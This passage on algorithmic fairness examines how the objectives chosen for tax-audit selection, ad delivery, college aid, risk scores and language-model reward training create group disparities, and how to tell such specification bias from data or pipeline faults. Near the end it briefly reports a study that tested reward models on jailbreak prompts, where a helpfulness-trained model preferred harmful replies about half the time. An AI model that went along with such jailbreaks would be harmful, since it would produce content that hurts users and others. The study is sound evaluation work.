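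| Target | Tax recovered per year | Audits that find no significant error | Cost of the audits | Who gets audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion | Mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody in the top fifth |
| Dollars understated | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion | Mostly people with high incomes |

Neither model is faulty. Misreporting becomes more common as income rises, but errors by people with modest incomes are easier to predict with confidence. A simpler linear model, close to what the IRS has traditionally used, was worse at finding errors, and 12.8% of its audits found nothing significant. Yet it recovered $6.07 billion and audited the rich more often than the poor. Predicting errors better therefore moved audits towards people with lower incomes and halved the revenue. When the researchers tried to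 correct the random forest by requiring it to detect misreporting equally often at every income level, revenue fell to $0.69 billion. Changing the target shifted audits towards the rich far more and also raised revenue.

The pattern reverses when the agency has a fixed budget instead of a fixed number of audits. The IRS can audit many low-income returns by mail, whereas auditing someone in the highest tenth of incomes costs up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When Black and colleagues selected people by expected return per dollar of audit cost, nearly all the audits fell on people with low incomes, whichever model made the predictions. With a budget of $125 million and the model that predicts dollars, this rule recovered $21.1 billion. Auditing people in order of that model's predictions, without regard to cost, recovered only $2.2 billion on the same budget.

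Those figures probably overstate the return on cheap audits. They combine the amounts recovered in thorough random audits with the costs of ordinary ones, which may consist of little more than a letter. The IRS also treats a failure to reply as an admission. In one study of audits by mail, up to 75% of the decisions against taxpayers involved no reply, undeliverable mail or too little evidence, and some of those people may have owed nothing. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) used the agency's internal accounts and reached the opposite ranking in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*. They estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing people above the 90th income percentile brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median.

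The choice of target also affects racial disparities in IRS audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for tax year 2014. Because the IRS does not record race, the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked the method against North Carolina voter records. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a range unchanged in the published version (2025).

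Much of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers with low and middle incomes. The credit is refundable, so people whose credit exceeds their tax bill receive the excess as a payment. Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of EITC audits, according to Fortune (2024). To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits again, this time to simulate selecting EITC claimants for audit under different goals. They also simulated an "oracle", a selection method with complete information about every taxpayer's errors before any audit. In the simulations, as in reality, about 1.45% of claimants faced an audit.

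| What the audits look for | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average understatement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Over-claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Over-claimed credits, oracle | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| All understated tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| All understated tax, oracle | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

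Changing the target from over-claimed credits to all understated tax also changes which group faces more audits. People over-claim credits mainly by listing children who do not qualify, and about 27% of Black claimants had made such an error, compared with 16% of others. The rules may contribute to this difference, because an unmarried person generally cannot claim a partner's child, even when helping to support the child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. However, the largest sums of unpaid tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. An audit limited to over-claimed credits misses much of what they owe, because it can recover no more than the maximum credit, which was $6,143 in 2014.

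The oracle's results help separate the effect of the objective from that of prediction errors. Even with perfect knowledge of over-claimed credits, the IRS would audit Black claimants at a rate 1.08 percentage points higher than others, a little over half of the actual gap of 1.96 points. Some of the rest may come from faulty predictions. For example, birth certificates more often lack the father's details when the child appears on a Black taxpayer's return, which makes a genuine claim harder to confirm. The IRS keeps its exact selection method secret, but official documents describe its main EITC audit programme as a search for people who do not qualify for credits. The simulation with that target came close to the real audit rates.

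### Intended, known and unforeseen exclusion

People can have very different intentions when they set objectives that produce similar figures, and some want to exclude a group. In 2016 ProPublica journalists bought housing advertisements on Facebook that openly excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". A neutral objective can exclude a group less visibly. Ali and colleagues found that a picture alone can change who sees an advertisement, so a landlord who wanted only white tenants could ask for the most clicks and choose a picture that the software would show mainly to white users. The records would look the same as those of a landlord who simply liked the picture, so the motive would be hard to prove.

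Other owners do not want to exclude anyone but know that their objective will. Financial-aid leveraging is an example. Its purpose is to attract people who can pay, and a college almost certainly knows that poor applicants cannot. The IRS likewise knew that it audited many people with low incomes. The high audit rate for the EITC dates from a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted stricter enforcement and Republicans in the House of Representatives agreed to preserve the credit's funding.

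Sometimes nobody foresees that a goal will disadvantage a group. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) says the racial gap in audits appears to be "an unintended consequence of dated IRS systems and policies". That is plausible, as the agency had no data on race. But someone could have suspected the gap earlier. Elzayn and colleagues mention a 2019 analysis in which the ten most heavily audited counties had mostly Black populations. Failing to foresee an effect is a weaker excuse when an organisation could easily have checked for it.

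An unforeseen effect also becomes a known one once someone reports it. The racial findings first appeared in January 2023. In a letter that September (IRS, 2023), the agency's commissioner told the Senate Finance Committee that internal research had broadly confirmed them, and promised substantially fewer postal audits focused on the EITC and similar credits. From then on, keeping the old objective would have meant accepting its effect on Black taxpayers. But Hood (2026) reported in September, in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, that audits still focus overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, and that people with middle incomes are the least likely to face one.

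These distinctions matter for assigning blame, but much less to a family waiting for a refund, which the IRS usually freezes during an audit, or to someone who never hears about a job. An owner who meant no harm may deserve no punishment and still have good reason to change the objective.

### When a legitimate aim is a good defence

A system's owners usually defend such objectives by citing their purpose. A college needs money to teach anyone, an advertiser has a limited budget, and a tax agency ought to collect what people owe. This defence cannot be dismissed outright, because almost any useful way of choosing people will favour some groups over others. If unequal results were enough to condemn an objective, a hospital could not give priority to the sickest patients when one group was sicker than another.

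A good aim justifies an objective that disadvantages a group only if the objective serves the aim in practice, no alternative would serve it nearly as well and do less harm, and the benefit is worth what the group loses. Courts ask related questions when they assess business necessity or objective justification.

An owner can guarantee that the defence succeeds by describing the aim narrowly enough. If a college says its aim is to get the most tuition from each dollar of aid, no other objective could serve that aim better, because the aim restates the objective. The defence is informative only if outsiders also have reason to value the aim, such as educating students or funding public services. Kasy's complaint about treating profit as the standard of fairness applies here too.

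Deciding whether an alternative model works "nearly as well" as the original also requires judgement. In 2020 the lending company Upstart agreed to let a civil rights law firm look for a version of its model with a smaller gap between Black and white applicants. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the investigators tried different combinations of inputs and found one that narrowed the gap but predicted somewhat less well. The law firm argued that the loss was small enough for the two models' performance to count as equivalent, but there is no settled rule for how much loss is acceptable.

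For colleges, the defence depends on how they use the money, and it is stronger for a college close to bankruptcy than for one that wants to climb the rankings. A full scholarship costs $80,000 over four years, so the $240,000 in Quirk's example would pay for three, ignoring the cost of teaching the extra students. A college that spent its gains this way would help three poor students instead of one, and its critics would have little to complain about. Quirk suggests that colleges can instead use the money to attract more rich students, or gifted ones who will improve the college's reputation. Poor applicants then lose their aid and get nothing in return. A college could avoid this by reserving part of its budget for applicants with the greatest need and using the rest to maximise tuition. It would earn less, by an amount that would vary between colleges.

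Whether saving money justifies showing an advertisement mostly to one group depends on what is advertised. Nobody loses much by missing an advertisement for cosmetics, so saving money is reason enough to show it mostly to women. Someone who misses a job or a flat loses more, and cannot complain about an advertisement they never saw. The justification fails most clearly for the science careers campaign, because the advertiser wanted to reach both sexes and the system's search for cheap views worked against that. If an employer only wants clicks at the lowest price, the system is doing what the employer wants, so the case against that objective has to rest on fairness to the people left out. In the invented example, showing the advertisement equally to both sexes would reduce views by 11%. That seems a modest loss when the advertisement is for a job, but it would grow with the difference in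 price between the two audiences.

In the tax case, whether the audit target is a mistake depends on how the IRS states its aim. If the agency wants to collect as much unpaid tax as possible with a given number of audits, looking only for over-claimed credits is a mistake. Predicting all understated tax finds $10,164 per audit instead of $5,952, and about 90% of the audits find an error under either target. The agency might instead say that its aim is to stop improper payments, which the target fits exactly. Those payments are a serious problem. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that 26.5% of the money paid out through refundable credits in 2025 was improper, about $28.1 billion. But the IRS estimated the total gap between taxes owed and taxes paid on time at $540 billion a year for 2017 to 2019, so it still needs a reason to give credits priority.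 Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require it to. The Treasury's advisory committee says that pressure from Congress and government auditors over credit payments influenced how officials set the algorithms.

The IRS has a stronger argument based on the cost of audits. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs $369.70 on average, and auditing any other EITC return costs $23.09. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that looking for all understated tax would raise the share of these business returns from 3% to 93% of EITC audits, and the average cost of an audit from about $33 to $345. The average audit would still find far more after subtracting its cost ($10,164 less $345, compared with $5,952 less $33). But an agency with a fixed budget also has to consider how much it finds per dollar spent, which is about $178 when it looks for over-claimed credits and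 $29 when it looks for all understated tax. With the higher costs of the thorough random audits, the figures are about $21 and $10. These averages would fall as the agency worked further down its list, but they explain why an underfunded agency might choose the narrower target even if it cared only about revenue.

That argument leaves out what people do after an audit. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* that in-person audits generally make people report their taxes much more accurately in later years, while postal audits sometimes make them less compliant. The cheaper postal audits may therefore lose some of the revenue they appear to gain. The IRS could also pursue the broader target more cheaply by requesting business records by post, which it said in 2023 it would study.

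Meanwhile, the agency has less capacity for expensive audits. *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026) reports that it lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and audits brought in $3.5 billion less that fiscal year, according to CBS News (*IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*). With fewer skilled examiners, IRS officials can more plausibly say that they have no good alternative to cheap audits of poor people. Politicians can't make the same argument, because they decide how many examiners the agency can afford.

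## Telling a biased specification from biased data or a biased pipeline

Elzayn and colleagues could separate the effect of the objective from that of faulty predictions by simulating tax audits with perfect information. Investigators can rarely run such an experiment. They usually start with an unequal result and must work out whether the cause is the objective, the data or the way engineers built the model. If they wrongly blame the data, they may spend months collecting more without fixing the problem.

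### Where published classifications put the target

Several researchers have classified the sources of bias, but they assign the same fault to different sources. Suresh and Guttag list six. *Historical bias* comes from the state of the world, *representation bias* from too few examples of some kinds of people, and *measurement bias* from choosing or recording features and labels badly. *Aggregation bias* comes from fitting one model to groups that need different ones, *evaluation bias* from testing on unsuitable data or with unsuitable measures, and *deployment bias* from using a model for a task other than the intended one. A later version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021), has seven.

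The 2019 list has no category for the specification. Its measurement bias category covers both choosing a poor target and recording a good one inaccurately. In its example of a poor target, a college reduces a student's success to a grade average, which ignores other kinds of success.

Fazelpour and Danks treat problem specification as a separate stage, before data, modelling and deployment. But they put biased labels under data and the choice of objective function under modelling, so the parts of a specification are split across three headings. Hellström and colleagues, who coined "specification bias", place it within data generation.

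| Fault | Suresh and Guttag | Fazelpour and Danks | Hellström and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poor choice of target variable | Measurement | Problem specification | Data generation |
| Labels copied from prejudiced decisions | Measurement | Data | The state of the world |
| Too few records of one group | Representation | Data | Data generation |
| An unsuitable loss function | No separate category | Modelling | Learning |

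Even people who have found a badly chosen target may describe the fault as one in the data. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that software predicting cost underestimated how ill Black patients were, and they call their remedy a change to the data, namely the labels. They changed the quantity the model had to predict, which is part of the specification, without correcting any bills or adding any patients. Their description is still accurate for the file the training program reads, where one column replaces another.

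Looking up a fault in these classifications will not settle whether better data would fix it, but they are still useful for their intended purposes. Suresh and Guttag wanted engineers to have a common vocabulary, and they say that their categories overlap.

### Replacing one part at a time

A more direct method is to hold two of the three parts fixed, change the other, and see whether the disparity remains. Let $\text{gap}(s, d, p)$ be the disparity produced by specification $s$, data $d$ and pipeline $p$. Let $d^*$ be records that are true, complete and plentiful, and let $p^*$ be a pipeline that finds the best predictor the specification allows. An investigator can then compare the original gap with

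$$\text{gap}(s, d^*, p), \qquad \text{gap}(s, d, p^*) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{gap}(s', d, p)$$

where $s'$ is a different specification. There is no $s^*$, because nobody can call a specification perfect without appealing to a norm. Specification bias, as defined earlier, can exist only if $\text{gap}(s, d^*, p^*)$ is above zero, that is, if a disparity survives when the data and the pipeline are both perfect. The norm must also condemn that disparity.

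The method works only if "gap" means the same thing throughout. Among patients to whom the hospital software gave equal scores, there was almost no racial gap in cost but a large one in illness. An investigator who measured the gap in cost before changing the target and the gap in illness afterwards would be comparing two different things. "Perfect data" must also always mean perfect records of the quantities that the specification names, not records of something better or from a fairer world.

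Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer who collected more ratings of women, which did not help because the problem was in the labelling. Collecting more records repeats the selection of people for the data set, but each new record is still labelled in the same way. Conversely, choosing new labels will not help much if the data set contains too few women.

### Arrests and crimes

The replacement test shows why people disagree about whether to blame the data or the target when police forces use arrests to predict crime. Suppose 10% of people in each of two districts commit a crime in a given year. The police patrol the north more heavily, so they arrest 40% of offenders there and 20% in the south, and they never arrest an innocent person. A perfect predictor of arrest gives people in the north an average risk of 4% and people in the south 2%, although the same share of people offend in both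 districts.

Suppose the police say their target is crime. Then some of the labels are wrong, because the records list 6% of people in the north and 8% in the south as innocent when they are offenders. Perfect records would give both districts a rate of 10%, and the gap would disappear. By the replacement test, this is label bias, a form of data bias.

If the police say that their target is arrest, every label is already correct. The gap remains even though the data has no errors to fix, so by this test the bias is in the specification. The file, the model and the scores are identical in both cases, so the result of the test depends entirely on what the police say they are predicting.

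A police force could therefore move the fault from its data to its specification by rewording one sentence in a manual, but it would still rate people in the north as twice as risky as equally law-abiding people in the south. How officers use the scores is better evidence of the intended target than the manual is. If officers treat a high score as a sign that someone will commit a crime, the force needs to defend the scores as estimates of crime, whatever it calls them.

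Arrests can distort a system's inputs as well as its labels, so correcting only the labels can leave the inputs distorted. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Suresh and Guttag note that its inputs include earlier arrests of the defendant and of friends and family, while researchers who evaluate it usually have records of re-arrest rather than of new crimes.

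Perfect crime records might not remove every gap either. Suresh and Guttag point out that crime may really be more frequent in poorer neighbourhoods for historical reasons. A crime predictor would then give residents of those neighbourhoods higher scores even with faultless data, and the test cannot be used to decide whether that counts as bias.

### Labels copied from past decisions

Amazon's abandoned résumé-screening tool raises a similar question. It learned from the company's hiring records to give women lower scores. Coston mentions another case at St George's Medical School, where a program learned from earlier admissions decisions to screen out women and racial minorities.

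Amazon presumably knew whom it had hired, so its hiring records needed no correction. A better pipeline would have imitated the recruiters more faithfully. If the recruiters had favoured men, neither correcting the records nor improving the pipeline would have removed the gap, but a different target, such as job performance, might have. This supports Rudner and Toner's view that the tool was misspecified.

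Comparing two uses of the same model can confirm that the fault is not in the records. Hellström and colleagues consider a model that predicts whether a bank will accept a loan application. If the bank's staff are prejudiced, good predictions have to reproduce their prejudice. Those predictions would help an applicant decide whether to apply, but they would be harmful if the bank used them to make its decisions.

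Amazon's data could also explain the bias in two ways. First, someone could say that Amazon's target was always "good candidate" and that the recruiters' choices were expert opinions about who was good. A prejudiced opinion would then be a wrong label, and the fault would lie in the data, as it does when police say they are predicting crime. Second, if Amazon had hired few women, the tool might have judged women badly simply because it had too few examples. Outsiders don't have the data to find out how much each of these contributed.

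Changing the target would also have created a new data problem, because a company knows how well people perform only if it hired them. Fazelpour and Danks call this the *selective labels problem*. A better specification can therefore require records that do not exist.

### Faces and other rare examples

The case for blaming data is strongest when everyone accepts the system's target, as with a smile detector. If the detector makes more errors on dark-skinned women, and adding photographs of them evens out the errors, the fault was in the data. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial face-analysis programs did much worse on women with dark skin than on other people. Suresh and Guttag think a shortage of photographs of dark-skinned women was the likely cause.

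They also explain why the companies might not have noticed. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, two collections that developers used to test their programs. Suppose a program is right about 65% of dark-skinned women and 99% of everyone else. With the IJB-A proportions, its overall accuracy is

$$0.044 \times 65\% + 0.956 \times 99\% \approx 97.5\%$$

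which looks excellent. If dark-skinned women made up a quarter of the images, the same program would score 90.5%. The poor test did not cause the errors, but it let them through. Testing belongs to the pipeline, so this case involves two faults.

Some face classifiers must label every face male or female. They will be wrong about people who are neither, no matter how many photographs of those people engineers add to the training data. The fault is in the categories, which are part of the specification.

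Representative data can also be insufficient. If a group makes up 5% of the population, an accurate sample will contain few of its members, and Suresh and Guttag warn that the model may be less reliable for them. Such groups are vulnerable to choices engineers make later, such as shrinking a model to run on a phone. *Pruning* deletes most of a neural network's weights (its adjustable numbers), and *quantization* stores the weights less precisely.

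In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The pruned and unpruned networks had the same photographs and target, so only the pipeline differed. Deleting 95% of the weights reduced accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the rate at which the networks wrongly labelled hair as blond rose by 49.54% among men and by 6.32% among everyone else. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photographs, and other blond people 14%. The researchers conclude that pruning maintains overall performance by sacrificing performance on rare cases.

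Those percentages are relative increases, and they make the effect look larger than it was. For men the rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.39%, and for everyone else from 4.12% to about 4.38%. Men still had a lower error rate, and the gap narrowed slightly in percentage points. The clearest sign that pruning can widen a gap is that the rate doubled among older men, from 1.12% to about 2.26%, but hardly changed among young men.

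Even before pruning, the networks failed to recognise 63% of blond men, compared with 19% of other blond people. The shortage of photographs is a more plausible cause of that gap. Pruning added to the errors, but its effect was much smaller.

Hooker and colleagues found the photographs that pruning affected by comparing the most common answer of 30 pruned networks with that of 30 unpruned ones. The answers differed on 555 photographs with 30% of the weights deleted and on 5,057 with 95% deleted. Rare kinds of faces were over-represented among these photographs. The comparison does not require knowing anyone's group, so auditors can use it when they have no records of race or sex.

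Other pipeline choices also affect bias. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) used relatively long training because it made the networks both more accurate and less biased by the study's measures. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, Sara Hooker criticises the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data, and points out that changing a model's design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data.

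The type of model can have a similar effect. Doctors diagnose and monitor diabetes with a blood measurement called HbA1c, which differs in complicated ways by ethnicity and sex. Suresh and Guttag say that a single model for everyone may therefore suit no group well, even if each group has the same number of records. If a more flexible model does better with the same records and target, the fault was in the pipeline.

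That verdict can change with the owner's instructions. If the owner has forbidden the model to use ethnicity or sex, a flexible model may do no better than a simple one because it lacks the information it needs, and the fault lies in the permitted inputs. If engineers prune a model to save money when the owner would have accepted a larger one, pruning is a pipeline choice. But if the owner insisted that the model fit on a phone, the size limit is part of the specification, and even the best model of that size may do worse for rare groups.

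### When several parts are at fault

Replacing one part at a time can mislead when causes interact. Suppose a clinic offers extra care to anyone with a predicted cost above $5,000. Severely ill patients cost $10,000 in group 1 and $6,000 in group 2, but a computer fault has lost a third of group 2's bills, so the records show only $4,000. None of the severely ill patients in group 2 get extra care.

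If the clinic recovers the bills, the predictions for these patients rise to $6,000 and they all get care. They also all get care if the clinic leaves the bills alone and predicts severity instead. Either change removes the whole gap, so whichever the clinic tries first will seem to be the only one it needed.

In other cases, the clinic has to correct both the data and the specification. Suppose the bills are complete, the cut-off is $7,000, and doctors have failed to diagnose most of the severe illness in group 2. Completing the diagnoses will not help while the model predicts cost, because the patients' care still costs $6,000. Predicting diagnosed illness will not help much while the diagnoses are missing. Someone who tested the two changes separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

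The definition of specification bias deals with this by setting an order, in which the data and the pipeline are assumed to be perfect before the specification is judged. With the $5,000 cut-off, no gap then remains in who gets care, so the choice of cost is not at fault. With the $7,000 cut-off, the gap remains, so the choice of cost is at fault. This order keeps verdicts consistent, but it is a convention. Someone who wants to know what to fix should try the changes both separately and together.

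A system's own decisions can also produce the data that investigators later examine. Suresh and Guttag describe a factory that watches one group of workers more closely than others. Managers see more of that group's mistakes, so they watch the group even more closely and record more mistakes. By the time anyone investigates, the records reflect years of decisions about what to look for.

### When the available data shape the specification

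The replacement test assumes that one could improve the data without changing the specification. At CarCorp, the car-finance business that Passi and Barocas studied, the specification depended on the data. The team had too few records of dealers' decisions, so it gave up matching people with dealers and instead tried to predict who had a credit score above 500.

Better data were hard to get. Dealers had little reason to tell CarCorp whom they approved. CarCorp could not legally get exact credit scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, and people had no reason to consent, since the company did not make loans. The team tried free tax statistics by postal area, which did not help. It considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian but could not tell whether the data would be useful before paying for them.

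When the project stalled, the data scientist blamed the data, while a business analyst blamed the problem itself. He said that people come to CarCorp when they have had difficulty getting credit, and that poor credit has countless causes that no record captures. He was describing the difficulty of sorting people by credit score, which had not been the original task.

Both explanations are partly true. The cut-off of 500 would exclude a person with a score of 480 whom some dealer would gladly finance, even if credit scores were perfectly accurate. If that exclusion is unfair, the specification is at fault. But if the team had had good records of dealers' decisions, it would probably have kept its plan to match people with dealers and never adopted the cut-off. To avoid repeating this, a company needs to check what data it can get before it settles on a target, and perhaps pay dealers for their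 records.

### Testing whether a score predicts race better than success

Coston's test is designed for outsiders, who often have a system's scores but cannot retrain it with other data or another target. An investigator lists one or more *permissible* outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for what the score should predict, and an *impermissible* one, such as race. If the score does not predict the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one, the investigator has reason to doubt that the score measures what its makers intended.

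The investigator first fits a separate curve for each outcome, using data set aside for the purpose, to turn scores into probabilities of that outcome. This is necessary because a score built to predict grades is not a probability of belonging to any race. The next step is to calculate a loss for each person and outcome, for example the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. With one permissible outcome, the comparison for person $i$ is

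$$\delta_i = L_i(\text{impermissible}) - L_i(\text{permissible})$$

The score passes if the data give strong evidence that $\delta_i$ tends to be positive. When there are several permissible outcomes, the investigator ranks the losses for each person and tests whether the impermissible outcome tends to have larger losses. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

Coston tried this on records of American law students. A simple model used their admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was better predicted than all three permissible outcomes for only 2.4% of people, but failed for race, where the figure was 91%.

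The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because 93% of the people in the data were white. If a score carried no information, the fitted curve would give everyone a 93% probability of being white, so each white person would have a loss of $-\ln 0.93 \approx 0.07$. For above-median grades, it would give everyone a probability of about 50%, with a loss of $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Even a random score would therefore appear to predict race much better than it predicts grades. Coston introduces the separate curves partly to keep differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the comparison, but the curves do not remove this advantage.

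Coston also tested a model trained to make race hard to recover from its output. This model failed too, even though the correlation between its predictions and race was only 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the simple model. Coston takes the failure to show that information about race remained, but the high proportion of white people could also explain it.

Better evidence comes from a measure that does not depend on how common an outcome is. Given a randomly chosen white person and a randomly chosen non-white person, the simple model scored the white person higher 89% of the time. By the same measure, it ranked pairs correctly only 63% of the time for first-year grades and 76% for passing the bar. So the concern about race is justified, although the data set was missing some records, particularly those of non-white applicants.

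The test gave no clear answer for COMPAS. Coston used re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome, while stressing that it is a poor measure of crime. The scores failed to predict re-arrest better than they predicted whether a defendant was under 25. For race, they narrowly missed passing, with a $p$-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Passing would not have shown that the scores predicted crime, since a score can predict re-arrest better than it predicts race and still repeat the distortions in who gets arrested.

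A failed test also does not show where the fault lies. The law school model might have failed because first-year grades were a poor target, because the admission test favoured some groups, or because the sample was unrepresentative. Coston recommends collecting more evaluation data first and then re-examining the problem. Training a model on a different outcome is a replacement test of the specification. If that model passes, the original target was probably the source of the failure.

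### Comparing how hard outcomes are to learn

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a way to decide, before building the full system, whether to change the target or collect more data. Their method, AEquity, estimates how many records a model needs to learn the patterns in each group's data. They train an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses records and tries to reconstruct them, on samples of increasing size. They derive the estimate from how its errors shrink and report it as a base-2 logarithm.

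If groups with the same label differ greatly, they take this as a sign that the label means different things in each group and recommend using another label. They also compare each group with the combined data to decide whose records to collect. They recommend collecting equal numbers from each group if combining the groups makes the patterns no harder to learn, and concentrating on the disadvantaged group if it makes them harder.

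They tested the method on the three targets from the hospital cost study, using 1,024 patients' records. Among patients whom total cost marked as high-risk, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by 0.47, which means that about 39% more records were needed for one group than for the other. When the number of active chronic conditions defined high risk, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. AEquity therefore identified the target that Obermeyer and colleagues had found to be fairer, and did so with only about 3% of the data. But the researchers already knew which target was fairer, and among low-risk patients some difference remained with every target.

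For chest X-rays, the researchers kept the same target but changed whose images they collected. The performance gap between Black and White patients shrank for all nine diagnoses, by between 29% and 96.5%. But for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the model also became worse for both groups. Its accuracy measure fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients.

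A third experiment changed the target and the data together. Using an American health survey, Gulamali and colleagues compared death within one year and death within five years as targets. The difference between Black and White participants was 1.00 for one year and 0.60 for five, so they chose five years and also gave priority to data from Black participants. The two changes reduced the performance gap by up to 80%, and did more together than separately. But the original model predicted deaths over one year and the new one predicted deaths over five, so some of the improvement may come from switching to an easier prediction.

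Equal difficulty does not show that a label is right. If doctors overlook an illness equally often in two groups, the label may be wrong for both yet equally easy to learn. A difference in difficulty can also arise because one group has more varied health problems, even when the label is sound. The researchers acknowledge that AEquity cannot pinpoint the causes of bias in a data set. They did not check the X-ray labels for bias because they lacked more reliable diagnoses to compare them with. A hospital that finds a large difference would still need independent evidence, such as the laboratory results in the cost study, to decide whether the problem lies in the target or the records.

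## Specifications of language models: instructions and human ratings

A hospital can check a risk score against laboratory results, but no independent record shows which of two chatbot replies is better. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on *large language models*, which developers first train to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. A model that predicts text well may still answer questions badly, so developers also have to specify what a good reply is.

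Developers usually specify a language model's behaviour in four ways. *Rater guidelines* are instructions for people who choose between two replies to the same request. The developer fits a *reward model* to those choices to give any reply a numerical score, then trains the language model further towards replies with high scores. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. *Written rules of behaviour*, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describe how the model should respond in general. A *system prompt* is text that the model receives before each conversation. It may come from the developer or from an operator, a business that builds its own product on the model.

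The guidelines determine what a rating measures. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained two reward models on ratings from the AI company Anthropic, one on the half of the comparisons in which raters had chosen the more helpful reply and the other on the half in which they had chosen the less harmful one. They tested both models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness model. But the harmlessness model did no better than chance at recognising helpful replies. The two halves contain different conversations, so the guidelines may not explain the whole difference. Still, the raters in both halves could have followed their guidelines exactly.

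### How a 60% majority becomes 100%

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which relates the rewards of two replies, $r_1$ and $r_2$, to the share of raters who prefer reply 1:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

If 60% of raters prefer reply 1 and 40% prefer reply 2, the best fit makes $e^{r_1-r_2}$ equal to $0.6/0.4$, so the reward for reply 1 is higher by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. This fit is exact, since putting the two rewards back into the formula gives 60% and 40%. But a language model that only maximises reward will give reply 1 every time, because giving reply 2 even occasionally would lower its average reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the same thing happens when the raters split 51 to 49.

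In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of training with this penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability of reply $y$ before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the earlier model. Suppose the earlier model gave each reply half the time. After training, the model gives reply 1 60% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, 88% if $\beta$ is 5, and 98% if $\beta$ is 10. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the earlier model gave reply 1 80% of the time, the trained model gives it 86% of the time when $\beta$ is 1.

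Xiao and colleagues show that this distortion remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call *preference collapse*, the minority's preference practically disappears. When they replaced the usual penalty with one that encourages varied replies, the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's shrank by about 29% in one model and 41% in another. They changed the training objective, not the ratings, so at least part of the mismatch came from the specification.

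Always giving the majority's reply is not necessarily unfair. It pleases 60% of users, whereas a model that gave reply 1 at random 60% of the time would please only $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$. If the question is whether to suggest tea or coffee, the 40% lose very little. The complaint of unfairness is stronger when the same people are in the minority on many questions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a user whose tastes in formality, detail and style all differ from the majority's, so the model is wrong for them in all three respects.

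### Raters who differ for unrecorded reasons

Some minorities also have more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American high school students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. After the company trains the chatbot on its customers' ratings, the chatbot stops mentioning the grant to students who may need it to afford college.

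Suppose that reading about the grant lowers the benefit to each of 80 richer students by 1 unit and raises it for each of 20 poorer students by 50. Mentioning the grant then produces a net benefit of $1{,}000 - 80 = 920$. But if everyone rates honestly, 80% prefer the reply without the grant, so that reply gets a reward higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. The ratings represent the customers accurately, but they record only which reply each student prefers, not how much the choice matters to the student or how much money the student's family has.

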